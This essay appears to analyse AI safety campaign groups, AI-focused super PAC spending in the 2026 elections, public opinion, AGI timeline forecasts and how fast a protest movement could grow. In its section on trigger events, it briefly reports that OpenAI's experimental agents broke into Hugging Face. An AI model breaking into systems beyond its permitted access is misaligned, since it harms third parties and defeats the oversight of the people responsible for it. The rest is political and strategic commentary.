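In Congress, the bill to stop data centre construction divided populists from moderates more than Republicans from Democrats. The Republican senator Josh Hawley sympathised with the concerns behind it, while the Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman quickly condemned it. Leicht thinks this is a bad sign, because ideas that unite the two parties' fringes seldom become law. He also argues that no moderates were offering a gentler version of the pause that might benefit from the contrast with the bill. The *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which AI company employees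 signed four months later, was fairly close to that, though there is no evidence that protesters made it possible.

The Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism in September were much more partisan. But they followed Jacob Coxon's resignation and warnings from the heads of AI companies, not a wave of protests, so working only through insiders would not have prevented them. The government also has not rejected every safety measure. Hashim and Irwin report that in October its new Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on AI risks, including the control of models. It also asked Emil Michael, the official who had called EA's ideology "dangerous", to set up a system for reporting incidents.

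Voters seem less divided than politicians. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 83% of Americans agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. If Republicans and people who lean towards them make up 45% of adults, at least 62% of them must have agreed, even if everyone else did. But that poll came before the administration's campaign. In a Gallup poll in May 2026, 70% opposed data centres near their own communities, but the same calculation shows only that at least a third of Republicans and leaners were opposed. Neither poll can show whether campaigning has changed the gap between the parties.

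The risk will grow if one side does most of the organising. themayadecline's message about corporate power may be popular, but many conservatives will see it as left-wing. One reader of Transformer warned that a left-wing movement won't sway a right-wing administration, and recalled that protests from Trump's supporters were crucial in fighting Senator Mike Lee's plan to sell public land. Until January 2029, any federal AI law will need either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses, so a movement that persuades only Democrats will probably not get one passed.

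## What have the new campaign groups achieved?

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in May 2023 to build a popular movement demanding an international pause in the development of the most powerful AI systems. Others have since started similar groups, and by 2026 political committees were spending tens of millions of dollars on elections because of AI. All of these organizations can point to activity, such as marches, members and signatures. It is harder to show that they changed what a voter, a legislator or a company did.

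| Group | Began | Founder's background | Main demand | Clearest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encode AI | 2020 | Student activism | Legal duties for AI companies | Co-sponsored SB 53, a Californian transparency law |
| PauseAI | 2023 | Software | A pause by international agreement | 60 British parliamentarians signed its letter criticising Google |
| PauseAI US | 2023 | EA | The same | Volunteers who lobby Congress |
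| ControlAI | 2023 | An AI safety start-up | A ban on superintelligence | More than 100 British parliamentarians backed binding rules |
| StopAI | 2024 | Street activism | A permanent ban on AGI | Publicity |
| Humans in Control | 2026 | AI safety recruitment | A treaty against AI that humans can't control | Too early to say |

PauseAI keeps within the law. It lists international protests in May and November 2024, another around the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and a demonstration at the European Parliament. It also courts legislators, as it describes in *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* reports that volunteers at the group's 2026 conference made signs, trained as lobbyists, went to meetings and then protested. Its writer came away more supportive of PauseAI, having found the group's strategy more reasonable than expected.

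StopAI's members have blocked the entrances to OpenAI's offices. The group is best known for the moment when somebody served Sam Altman with a subpoena for their trial while he was on stage in San Francisco. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat by a senior StopAI member, and both StopAI and PauseAI condemned violence. Other activists went on hunger strike that year in the Bay Area, Britain and India. One of them, Michael Trazzi, fasted outside Google DeepMind's London offices for a week. He told Transformer that pressuring a company means "coming every day" and "actually being annoying", and that a brief PauseAI protest had frustrated him.

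Humans in Control (a different group from Humans First) is organising for the 2028 presidential election. It uses a "snowflake" model, in which paid staff train volunteer leaders, who recruit and lead their own teams. It concentrates on states that vote early in the primaries, where a few volunteers at a candidate's meetings can get the candidate to answer on the record. It wants the next president to take executive action on AI in early 2029, and eventually a treaty banning the development of superintelligence without strong evidence that people can control it. It planned a day of presentations across the country for 14 November 2026.

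Humans in Control is unusually frank about how it could fail. It warns that its volunteers might care about scams and lost jobs but not about losing control of AI, or might campaign for policies that don't reduce the danger. It also says that turnout matters less than whether people stay, take on responsibility and run teams without close supervision. These are better measures than most campaign groups use, but Humans in Control is too young to report results.

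### How many of them came from EA?

Three of the six groups in the table had founders from EA or AI safety. Holly Elmore worked at Rethink Priorities, the EA-linked research organisation behind the Pulse surveys, before leading PauseAI US. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI came from an AI alignment company. Vael Gates, who founded Humans in Control, had previously worked to bring researchers into AI safety.

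The groups also look for volunteers in the existing AI safety community. Humans in Control says its work is for the general public, but it appealed on LessWrong for volunteers, donors and introductions. In *Memo*, also posted on LessWrong, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2026) proposed a membership group called Firebell, whose members would agree that AI is an emergency and "make noise", in some cases with actual bells. 80,000 Hours, which Elmore blames for sending people to AI companies, now gives readers who can't change jobs a list of things they can do as citizens. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, tells them to talk to their families, post their views online and visit their representatives. He argues that large majorities already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that few people treat it as one of their most important issues.

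The new groups' methods are newer to AI safety than the people running them, although that is changing. In August 2026 Jon Warnow, who co-founded the climate group 350.org, took over from Gates at Humans in Control. In Britain, Pull The Plug's *About Us* lists an editor, a fundraiser and a head of technology, but no AI researchers. Pull The Plug wants the government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions. An assembly could easily decide that jobs or the environment matter more than extinction, and a group founded by AI safety researchers would be less likely to take that risk.

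### Small crowds and borrowed victories

The marches have been small. Elmore said in 2024 that PauseAI US often drew very few people because those who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". In 2026 *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* complained that only a little over 1,000 people had committed to a march on Washington named after Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The writer said the field had more people than that and urged those who had not committed to do so.

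The message may be part of the problem. In March 2026, Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. Human extinction scored lowest, at 14 out of 100, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Humans in Control starts with present harms for much the same reason, whereas PauseAI and ControlAI have built their campaigns on extinction risk.

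Longterm Wiki, an online compilation, lists no policy victories for PauseAI. The British signatures have some value, since a parliamentarian who has publicly called for binding rules will find it awkward to vote against them, but signing is easy and creates no law.

Encode AI has the strongest claim in the table. It sponsored California's SB 53 with two other organisations. The law, which the governor signed in September 2025, makes large AI developers publish their safety plans. In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside organisation that promotes it and often helps to write it, so there is a public record of who did the work. Some of the credit is clearly Encode's, though the governor's own expert panel had recommended more transparency. SB 53 is far milder than anything PauseAI wants.

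People outside AI safety won the biggest victories of 2026. In November, voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. Goldman Sachs told investors to expect temporary bans that could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. If bans on that scale took effect, residents worried about their bills might do more to slow AI than every group in the table. A safety group could claim some credit for the result in a town if it could show that it had knocked on doors for the measure there.

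### Are the groups short of money?

*AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates and an anonymous co-author, 25 November 2026) collects summaries of the grassroots groups. The groups wrote most of these themselves, and nobody independently checked their claims. The survey is therefore useful for learning which groups exist and what they say they need, but not for judging how well they are doing.

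Gates argues that donors have badly underfunded grassroots groups compared with the rest of AI safety, and that grassroots work may be the most underfunded area of all, given its urgency. The shortage affects both kinds of organisation that American campaigners use: charities, which can offer donors a tax deduction but can't support candidates, and political non-profits, which can do some election work but can't offer the deduction. Gates also describes a "scarcity mindset", in which people who never expect money stop making ambitious plans.

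Funding elsewhere in AI safety is large. Stan reported a $36 million grant to Redwood Research. *AI safety funder bulletin* says that the donor group Macroscopic Ventures planned to give away $100 million in 2026 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $20–40 million. An older guide, 80,000 Hours' *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given $1.1 million to the Center for AI Safety and $1.6 million to its political arm. If a campaign group with ten staff costs $1 million a year, Redwood's grant would fund one for 36 years.

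That proves the gap exists, but not that it is a mistake. Some funders may agree with Anton Leicht that organised campaigning does harm, and research groups may have more use for the money, since computing power is expensive. Gates, as a founder of one of the groups, naturally sees the case for them. A donor could learn more by funding several groups for a year and counting how many volunteer leaders were still active a year after the money ran out. If two groups each spent $500,000, one might have 20 such leaders, at a cost of $25,000 each, and the other 200, at $2,500 each, a difference that crowd sizes and petition totals would not show.

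### The election committees

Donors spent far larger sums on the 2026 elections. The largest super PAC on the industry's side is Leading the Future, which supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Several committees formed to oppose Leading the Future.

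| Committee | Backers or leaders | Known spending | November results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | $28.4m by mid-October | Won safe seats and one in Florida; lost in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina |
| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | About $15m on one primary | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
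| Tomorrow Together | Democratic strategists | $4m announced | All six candidates it opposed lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI company employees, unions of teachers and professors | $1.2m by mid-October | All five candidates it opposed lost |

AI-focused committees spent $72.3 million up to 6 November, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). The industry's side spent $27.9 million, while its opponents, who usually complain of being outspent, spent $44.4 million, about 60% more. Another tracker, cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), gives a total of $79 million across 68 seats.

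Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank. That and what it had spent by mid-October add up to only about half of the $100 million or more it launched with. Hashim and Irwin report that Brockman, OpenAI's president, withdrew a $25 million donation, which may partly explain the gap.

The committee's largest expenditure in a competitive general election was in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Two of its affiliates spent $4.8 million supporting her, according to press reports, though Gage found only $3.2 million in federal records. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Gage counts three competitive races that Leading the Future entered and lost. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts only South Carolina, presumably because he defined "competitive" more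 narrowly.

### Money or the Democratic wave?

Gage names nine general-election candidates whom Public First supported. All four Democrats won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and four of the five Republicans lost. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night. If Public First's support had been decisive, more than one of the Republicans should have won.

The same wave makes the records of Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance look better than they are. Both targeted Jon Husted in Ohio, so their eleven victories were over ten people, nine of them Republicans. Suppose each of the nine had an 80% chance of losing anyway. If the races were independent, all nine would lose about 13% of the time:

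0.8⁹ = 0.13

If each race independently had a 90% chance of going Guardrails' way, the chance of a clean sweep would be 39%. The real chance was higher, because a national swing moves races together. A Democratic wave can't explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Guardrails opposed, although something local might.

Husted's defeat shows how many groups were trying to influence these races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million trying to keep his opponent, Sherrod Brown, out of the Senate, but Brown won. A committee that announced $4 million for six races can hardly have been the main reason Husted lost.

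White also notes that committees inflate their records by backing people who are bound to win. The main crypto committee claimed to have won 92% of its races, but it had won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Anyone judging the AI committees should separate out safe seats too. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto and AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning, so being outspent was not much of a handicap in 2026.

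In an exit poll, 56% of respondents said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, point out that more people cited corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. Hashim thinks AI decided some local races and ballot measures but few votes for Congress. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks AI mattered more, and says anger about data centres helped Democrats win. These views are compatible if AI mostly gave people who were already angry with the government one more reason to vote against it.

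### Who won New York's 12th district?

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on the largest AI models. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and he came second. Their combined spending was nearly a third of Gage's total for the whole election.

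Leading the Future had defeated the candidate it targeted. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Public First could therefore say that its position on AI had prevailed even though its candidate lost.

To believe that, we would want to know what Lasher thought before the money arrived. If he had taken the same position a year earlier, Public First did not change it. If he toughened his position during the campaign, emails or testimony from his staff might show whether they were reacting to Public First's advertisements, to Bores himself or to their own polls. We could also compare him with Democrats in similar primaries where no AI committee spent anything.

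That comparison might not favor Public First. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found Democratic campaigns using messages about holding technology companies to account in 136 races for federal office or state governor, spending perhaps $60 million. The group had found only two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies and has an interest in calling the message a success, but candidates don't usually spend that much on messages that do badly in their own polling. Many Democrats evidently reached this position without a safety committee's help, and they usually talked about corruption and the cost of living.

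Evidence of a committee's effect on votes is easier to produce, provided the committee plans for it. Public First could have sent leaflets and canvassers to a randomly chosen half of 200 precincts. If candidates' shares typically vary by 10 percentage points between precincts, comparing the two halves would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about four points. Matching precincts on past results would make the estimate more precise. Committees have little reason to publish such a test because they can already claim credit whenever their candidates win.

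Leading the Future probably cared less about this one seat than about scaring other legislators away from writing bills like the RAISE Act, but the evidence suggests that this failed. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the AI committees changed tactics after a bipartisan backlash. By October, Leading the Future was spending $200,000 to support Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's money less, and thinks they will probably pass a stronger bill than the one Jay Obernolte was sponsoring. If so, the list of sponsors in 2027 will be better evidence of influence than the committees' win rates.

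### Movement or substitute?

Most of the AI super PACs run national campaigns without volunteers. Their donors choose the candidates, consultants make the advertisements, and supporters have no vote on either. Public First, whose largest known backer is Anthropic, is therefore a donor-funded substitute for a movement.

This difference affects Public First's choices as well as its image. In Nebraska, its Republican arm supported Senator Pete Ricketts, its one named Republican winner. Another advertisement in that race attacked him for giving tax breaks to Meta. A committee can support such a candidate because it wants allies in both parties, but a group whose members had joined to fight the technology companies might well have refused.

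Guardrails Alliance is closer to a movement, because some of its money comes from unions and many individual employees. It also wants to make AI money "politically toxic" so that candidates refuse it, which is an aim members could take up themselves. But its known spending was less than a tenth of what Public First spent on Bores.

One test of a campaign group is how much of it would survive the loss of its largest donor. When donations to Leading the Future stopped, nobody campaigned to save it. Public First would face the same test if Anthropic stopped funding it or lost much of its value. One commenter in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) estimated at least a 10% chance that the leading AI companies could lose something like 80% of their value within two years. Humans in Control has prepared for this a little by seeking small regular donations and refusing money from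 AI companies' founders and top executives, although it accepts money from other employees.

Some of those employees have already had influence without a committee. Brockman withdrew his $25 million after a backlash from OpenAI's staff. *Transformer* says its reporting helped provoke the backlash, but the staff also had leverage that PauseAI's marchers outside the building lack, because OpenAI needs its staff to come to work.

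## Can a new movement grow in time?

The new campaign groups may be small only because they are young. But in one of the anonymous comments Koehler published, the writer said that creating a new movement "seems infeasible on the relevant timescales". That judgment depends on how long a movement needs to gain influence and how long remains before people make the main decisions about AI, and the commenter gave no figure for either.

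The commenter was also thinking of something like a second EA, designed to make AGI go well. That would take longer to build than a campaign with one demand, because its members would have to learn to think through unfamiliar problems as well as turn up. So there could be enough time to build a popular campaign even if there isn't enough to build a new EA.

### How much time is left?

The shortest forecasts became shorter in November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Three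 months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was less than 4% under their most aggressive model.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, is nearly as alarmed (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting, but he still calls it a clear mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 no real chance (Mowshowitz 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*). Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, gives his own date in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). The longest forecast comes from a panel of experts and practised forecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May (Lee 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*).

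| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence that could overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
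| Erdil | Full automation | Even chance by 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AGI | Median of 2050 |

The forecasts differ partly because people are forecasting different things. The panel counts a system as AGI only if it beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks and costs no more than five times as much as a person. Lee contrasts this with the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, which predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it, so it will be hard to tell in a year's time whether Benaich was right.

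The panel's date probably deserves less weight than the others because it is older than METR's estimate and similar forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. But someone can underestimate the next 18 months and still be right that the last few steps will take decades.

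A movement's deadline depends on its goal, and none of these dates is quite that deadline. Mowshowitz distinguishes the arrival of a given ability from the "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. A movement that wants to stop companies from building superintelligence has to win before the ability arrives. A movement concerned with the rights of AI systems, or with who shares the profits, might have years longer if humans are still in charge.

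The short forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, decided in August to forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible. A campaign that helped slow AI down would therefore give itself more time. On 30 November Dario Amodei called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", though he supports "pacing" the most advanced AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants AI research to pause as soon as possible and thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, probably under an international agreement. A ten-year agreement would have to survive at least two American presidential elections, so it might still need a movement's support even if that movement grew too late to help secure it.

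"Infeasible" therefore seems too strong, even on the shortest forecasts. Lifland and colleagues leave at least a 35% chance that AI will not be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Suppose a campaign needs three years, and there is a 30% chance the main decisions will still be open by then. If it achieved nothing in the meantime, it would have to do a little over three times as much good as an equally expensive project that worked at once. That is a lot to ask, but some campaigns might manage it. Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it assumes nothing crucial can happen in 2027 or has no fallback for a longer wait.

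### How fast would it have to grow?

If a movement's numbers double at a steady rate, the time it needs is:

years needed = doubling time × log₂(target size ÷ present size)

For example, a movement with 5,000 active supporters would have to grow to 200 times its size to reach a million, which takes 7.6 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 200). If its numbers doubled every year, it would get there in 7.6 years, in the middle of 2034. Doubling every three months would shorten that to 1.9 years, or late 2028.

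The same formula shows how fast the movement would have to grow to meet different deadlines, starting in December 2026:

| A million active supporters by the end of | Numbers must double about every |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 7 weeks |
| 2029 | 5 months |
| 2040 | 22 months |
| 2050 | 38 months |

EA grew by 20–25% in 2025. At that rate, it would double every three to four years, and its 4,900 committed people would become a million in 24 to 29 years. This supports the anonymous commenter's view, at least for movements that grow as EA does.

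Steady doubling is an optimistic assumption. People who are easy to recruit join first, and some of them leave. If each supporter brings in one new person a year but 30% of existing supporters drop out, the movement grows by 70% a year instead of 100%, and reaching a million takes ten years instead of 7.6. A group that doubles every three months also has to train newcomers almost as soon as they arrive, so that they can recruit the next group.

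But a movement may not need a million people. Reaching 50,000 takes only 3.3 doublings, or ten months at the faster rate. Spread evenly, 50,000 people would be about 115 per congressional district, enough to fill a room at a representative's town hall.

Alliances can speed up growth through bloc recruitment, in which existing groups join whole. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that ten organisations with 100,000 members each take up the cause, and 1% of their members act. Those 10,000 people would triple our movement of 5,000, saving it 1.6 doublings, or more than a year and a half at the slower rate. The movement would still be far from a million people. To reach that number at 1%, it would need allies with about 100 million members in total. If 10% acted, the same ten organisations would supply 100,000 people and save 4.4 doublings. So persuading a union to train its branch officers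 may help more than getting several more organisations to sign a declaration.

"At once" also leaves out the time it takes to win over the leaders. The Future of Life Institute spent months doing so before its meeting in New Orleans, and most of its partners have yet to show how many members they can mobilize.

### Three movements that grew

The American campaign to freeze nuclear weapons and the British climate group Extinction Rebellion are good evidence that a movement can become powerful within three years, though effective altruism has taken much longer.

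| | Start | Peak | Result | Networks it drew on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear freeze | 1980 | 1982–83 | The House backed a freeze; the Senate did not | Quakers, churches, older peace groups |
| Extinction Rebellion | 2018 | 2019 | Parliament declared a climate emergency | Direct-action and environmental groups |
| EA | 2009 | None clear yet | About half of AI safety's funding in 2024 | Oxford philosophers, GiveWell, rationalists |

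The freeze began with *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, a short document in which the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In November 1980 voters in part of western Massachusetts approved the idea. In June 1982 as many as a million people marched in New York, and that year voters in nine of the ten states with a freeze on the ballot supported it. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, three years after Forsberg's document came out.

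Forsberg's demand was new, but much of the movement behind it already existed. She took the proposal to peace organisations such as the American Friends Service Committee and the Fellowship of Reconciliation, both of which dated from the First World War. They had offices, mailing lists and members who already went to meetings. Local churches and doctors' groups then spread it further.

The nuclear freeze movement never got a freeze. The Senate rejected the proposal, and in 1984 Ronald Reagan won 49 states against an opponent who had endorsed it. Reagan did soften his language about the Soviet Union, and in 1987 he signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the peace movement much of the credit, but the treaty also needed Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power two years after the House voted for a freeze. Anyone who expects a crucial decision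 on AI in 2027 can't wait four years for that kind of influence.

Extinction Rebellion was faster. It launched publicly in October 2018, and the following April its supporters occupied sites in central London for eleven days while police made more than a thousand arrests. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, by a member of Social Change Lab, credits the group's "Summer of Uprising" with getting Parliament to adopt the language of a climate emergency. But Parliament made its declaration on 1 May, before the summer, so any credit belongs to the April protests. The declaration did not bind the government. In June Britain passed a law to reach net zero emissions by 2050, the date recommended by the government's own advisers. Extinction Rebellion had demanded 2025.

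Counting from 2018 makes Extinction Rebellion's growth look faster than it was. Its founders came largely from Rising Up!, a small network of experienced activists, and the public had already been hearing about climate change for thirty years. It also emerged in the same months as the school strikes and an alarming United Nations report. According to Waging Nonviolence, the climate movement organised for decades before its defining moment.

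Growth can slow, as it did at EA's Giving What We Can, which started in 2009 with 23 members and had about 1,000 by 2015 and about 10,000 by 2025. Its membership doubled about once a year at first, then about once every three years. EA gained influence over AI much faster than it gained members, because one foundation supplied so much of the money. Another movement could do the same if it found a donor that rich, but it would then have EA's problem of depending on one donor.

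The school strikes are a harder case for the view that fast-growing movements are always older ones under a new name. Greta Thunberg began her strike alone outside the Swedish parliament in August 2018. By March 2019, more than a million students were on strike worldwide. That is 20 doublings, or about one every ten days. Environmental groups helped, but the more important network was probably the schools themselves, which already brought students together every day. Joining was also easy, since a student only had to miss a day of class.

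### Why famous cases mislead

People remember these movements because they grew. If 200 campaigns start and four become famous, all four may have grown quickly, but a new campaign's chance of joining them is only 2%. To estimate the odds fairly, researchers would need to list every campaign that started in a given year, including those that never attracted many people, and check how large each was three years later.

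PauseAI would be on such a list. By December 2026 it was more than three and a half years old, and AI safety groups were still struggling to attract large crowds. The freeze had gone from a document to a House vote in less time. This doesn't mean PauseAI can't grow, since it spent its first years campaigning on a danger that few people had seen any sign of. But it is a more typical example than Extinction Rebellion.

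Movements that grow fast can also fade quickly. The freeze campaign was declining by 1984, and Extinction Rebellion has not matched its 2019 impact since. That would not matter much if the main decisions on AI came in 2027 or 2028. If Erdil is right about 2040, a campaign that peaked in 2028 would have to keep its members for twelve years or start again.

### Are the conditions in place?

Social Change Lab's essay lists five things a movement needs: grievances that many people share, trigger events, leaders with a compelling story, resources, and political opportunities. According to the essay, there were few shared grievances about AI when it was written. People were "more infatuated with AI than fearful of it", and their complaints were scattered.

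This is no longer true of Americans' general opinion. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans) and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers.

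The country has roughly 270 million adults, so about 170 million of them think AI is moving too fast. A million active supporters would be only 0.6% of that group. A new movement therefore has plenty of sympathisers, but sympathising takes no effort, and the survey did not cover what people would do about their concern.

People worried about AI also don't all share one grievance. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a truck driver in rural Minnesota who pictured driverless trucks on his interstate day and night, and a teacher in Utah who was angry that the president was letting companies do whatever they wanted. Both might join a campaign for stricter rules, but the driver would want to know what it would do for his job.

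When AI Futures Project compared its *AI 2027* scenario with events in August, the biggest apparent error was overestimating how much AI would matter to the public. The survey it had chosen as a measure showed no increase. The group suspected that the survey was a poor measure, since AI seemed to be a much bigger subject than a year earlier, and the autumn's polls and elections suggest that the group was right.

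The essay's judgement about leadership still holds. It says that AI safety had not found its "lead vocalist", and that even Geoffrey Hinton's warnings soon dropped out of the news. Jacob Coxon's resignation reached a vast audience, but he has not led a movement, and Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon each put off the other's supporters. The lack of a leader may matter less than the essay suggests, because the freeze had no leader as famous as Martin Luther King and its local groups still had plenty to do.

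Money is available, although donors have given little to grassroots groups. If a large funder decided to support a new group, it could hire organisers within months, so resources are probably the easiest condition to fix. The AI industry could respond by spending more too.

Political opportunities have improved. They usually open when people in power disagree, or when no party has a clear lead on an issue. Ortutay and Sanders note that even leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, while President Trump resisted because he feared that China would gain an advantage. Among adults, 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI and 67% disapproved. Yet AP-NORC found that only 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% trusted the Republicans more, while 39% trusted neither. Politicians in both parties could still gain by taking up the issue. The Congress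 elected in November seems more willing to regulate, though Trump can still veto its bills.

### What a trigger event can do

A trigger event is a disaster or injustice that suddenly makes a danger vivid to people who had paid it little attention. Waging Nonviolence argues that such events, including the Chernobyl accident and the murder of George Floyd, mostly amplify movements that already exist. Black Lives Matter began in 2013, seven years before Floyd's death, so millions of protesters already had a slogan and local groups to join.

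Organisation matters because people lose interest while they wait to join. Suppose an AI accident makes 100,000 people want to join a campaign. Each week the campaign takes in as many as it can, and half of those still waiting lose interest. If it can take in 1,000 people a week, it gains about 6,600 in all, compared with about 34,000 if it can take in 10,000 a week. These figures are invented, but they suggest a reason to fund a campaign group that still draws small crowds. Much of its value may lie in having trained volunteers ready when many more people want to join.

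According to the essay, the trigger for AI might be an autonomous weapon going badly wrong, a disastrous medical decision, sudden mass unemployment or a huge data breach. In July 2026 OpenAI's experimental agents broke into Hugging Face, and two months later Coxon resigned. Both events made the news and politicians responded, but neither had an obvious victim for the public to mourn. Campaign groups could learn a good deal by counting how many people joined in the month after each event and how many of them were still active at Christmas.

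A movement can't safely wait for a worse event to bring millions into the streets. Such an event might do terrible harm itself, and in the case that worries AI safety advocates most, nobody would be able to protest afterwards. Panic can also produce bad laws. In 2022, Aaron Scher usefully suggested preparing good arguments and materials beforehand so that people could direct the panic towards something helpful.

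### Is it too late to recruit students?

Scher was taking part in a discussion about whether AI safety had already run out of time to recruit. In *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?*, Leong (2022) had imagined somebody starting a local group. It takes two years to develop good programmes and two more to expand them. The group then runs for five years, its members take five years to become capable researchers, and they do five years of useful research. These stages add up to 19 years, so a group that started in 2022 would finish in 2041. Leong concluded that people who wanted to build such groups should hurry.

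Thomas Woodside replied that if timelines were short, the time to hurry had already passed. If AGI was five years away, he expected recruiting undergraduates "to not matter at all". He later clarified that he meant only undergraduates, and that talking to technology executives, policymakers and established researchers would have a different timetable. Scher agreed, and thought the most urgent time to reach people at graduate level and above could come as late as the last five years before AGI, though starting earlier would probably do more to change researchers' norms. Officials can use a good briefing the same week if they already have the authority to act.

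Leong's 19 years is the time a group needs to reach its full potential, so it overstates the delay. The first students can contribute sooner because they don't have to wait for the programmes to expand. By Leong's figures, someone who joined in 2022 could be a capable researcher by 2027. Another commenter, Justis, had the impression that many leading safety researchers did good work within about a year of starting. Leong also thought most of humanity's chance of survival might lie in futures where AGI comes later, which is a reason to keep recruiting for those futures even if they are not the most likely.

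Woodside's five years end in the middle of 2027. If Lifland and colleagues are right, AI will be doing much of the research before students who join now finish training for it. In that case, an organisation with one recruiter to spare should have that person recruit officials and experienced engineers. If Erdil's date of 2040 is closer, today's students have time for most of a career.

That discussion treated students as future researchers. But the school strikers of 2019 needed no training, and a student who will not publish useful research before 2030 can still visit a congressional office next month. Short timelines are therefore a much stronger argument against starting another undergraduate research fellowship than against asking undergraduates to protest.
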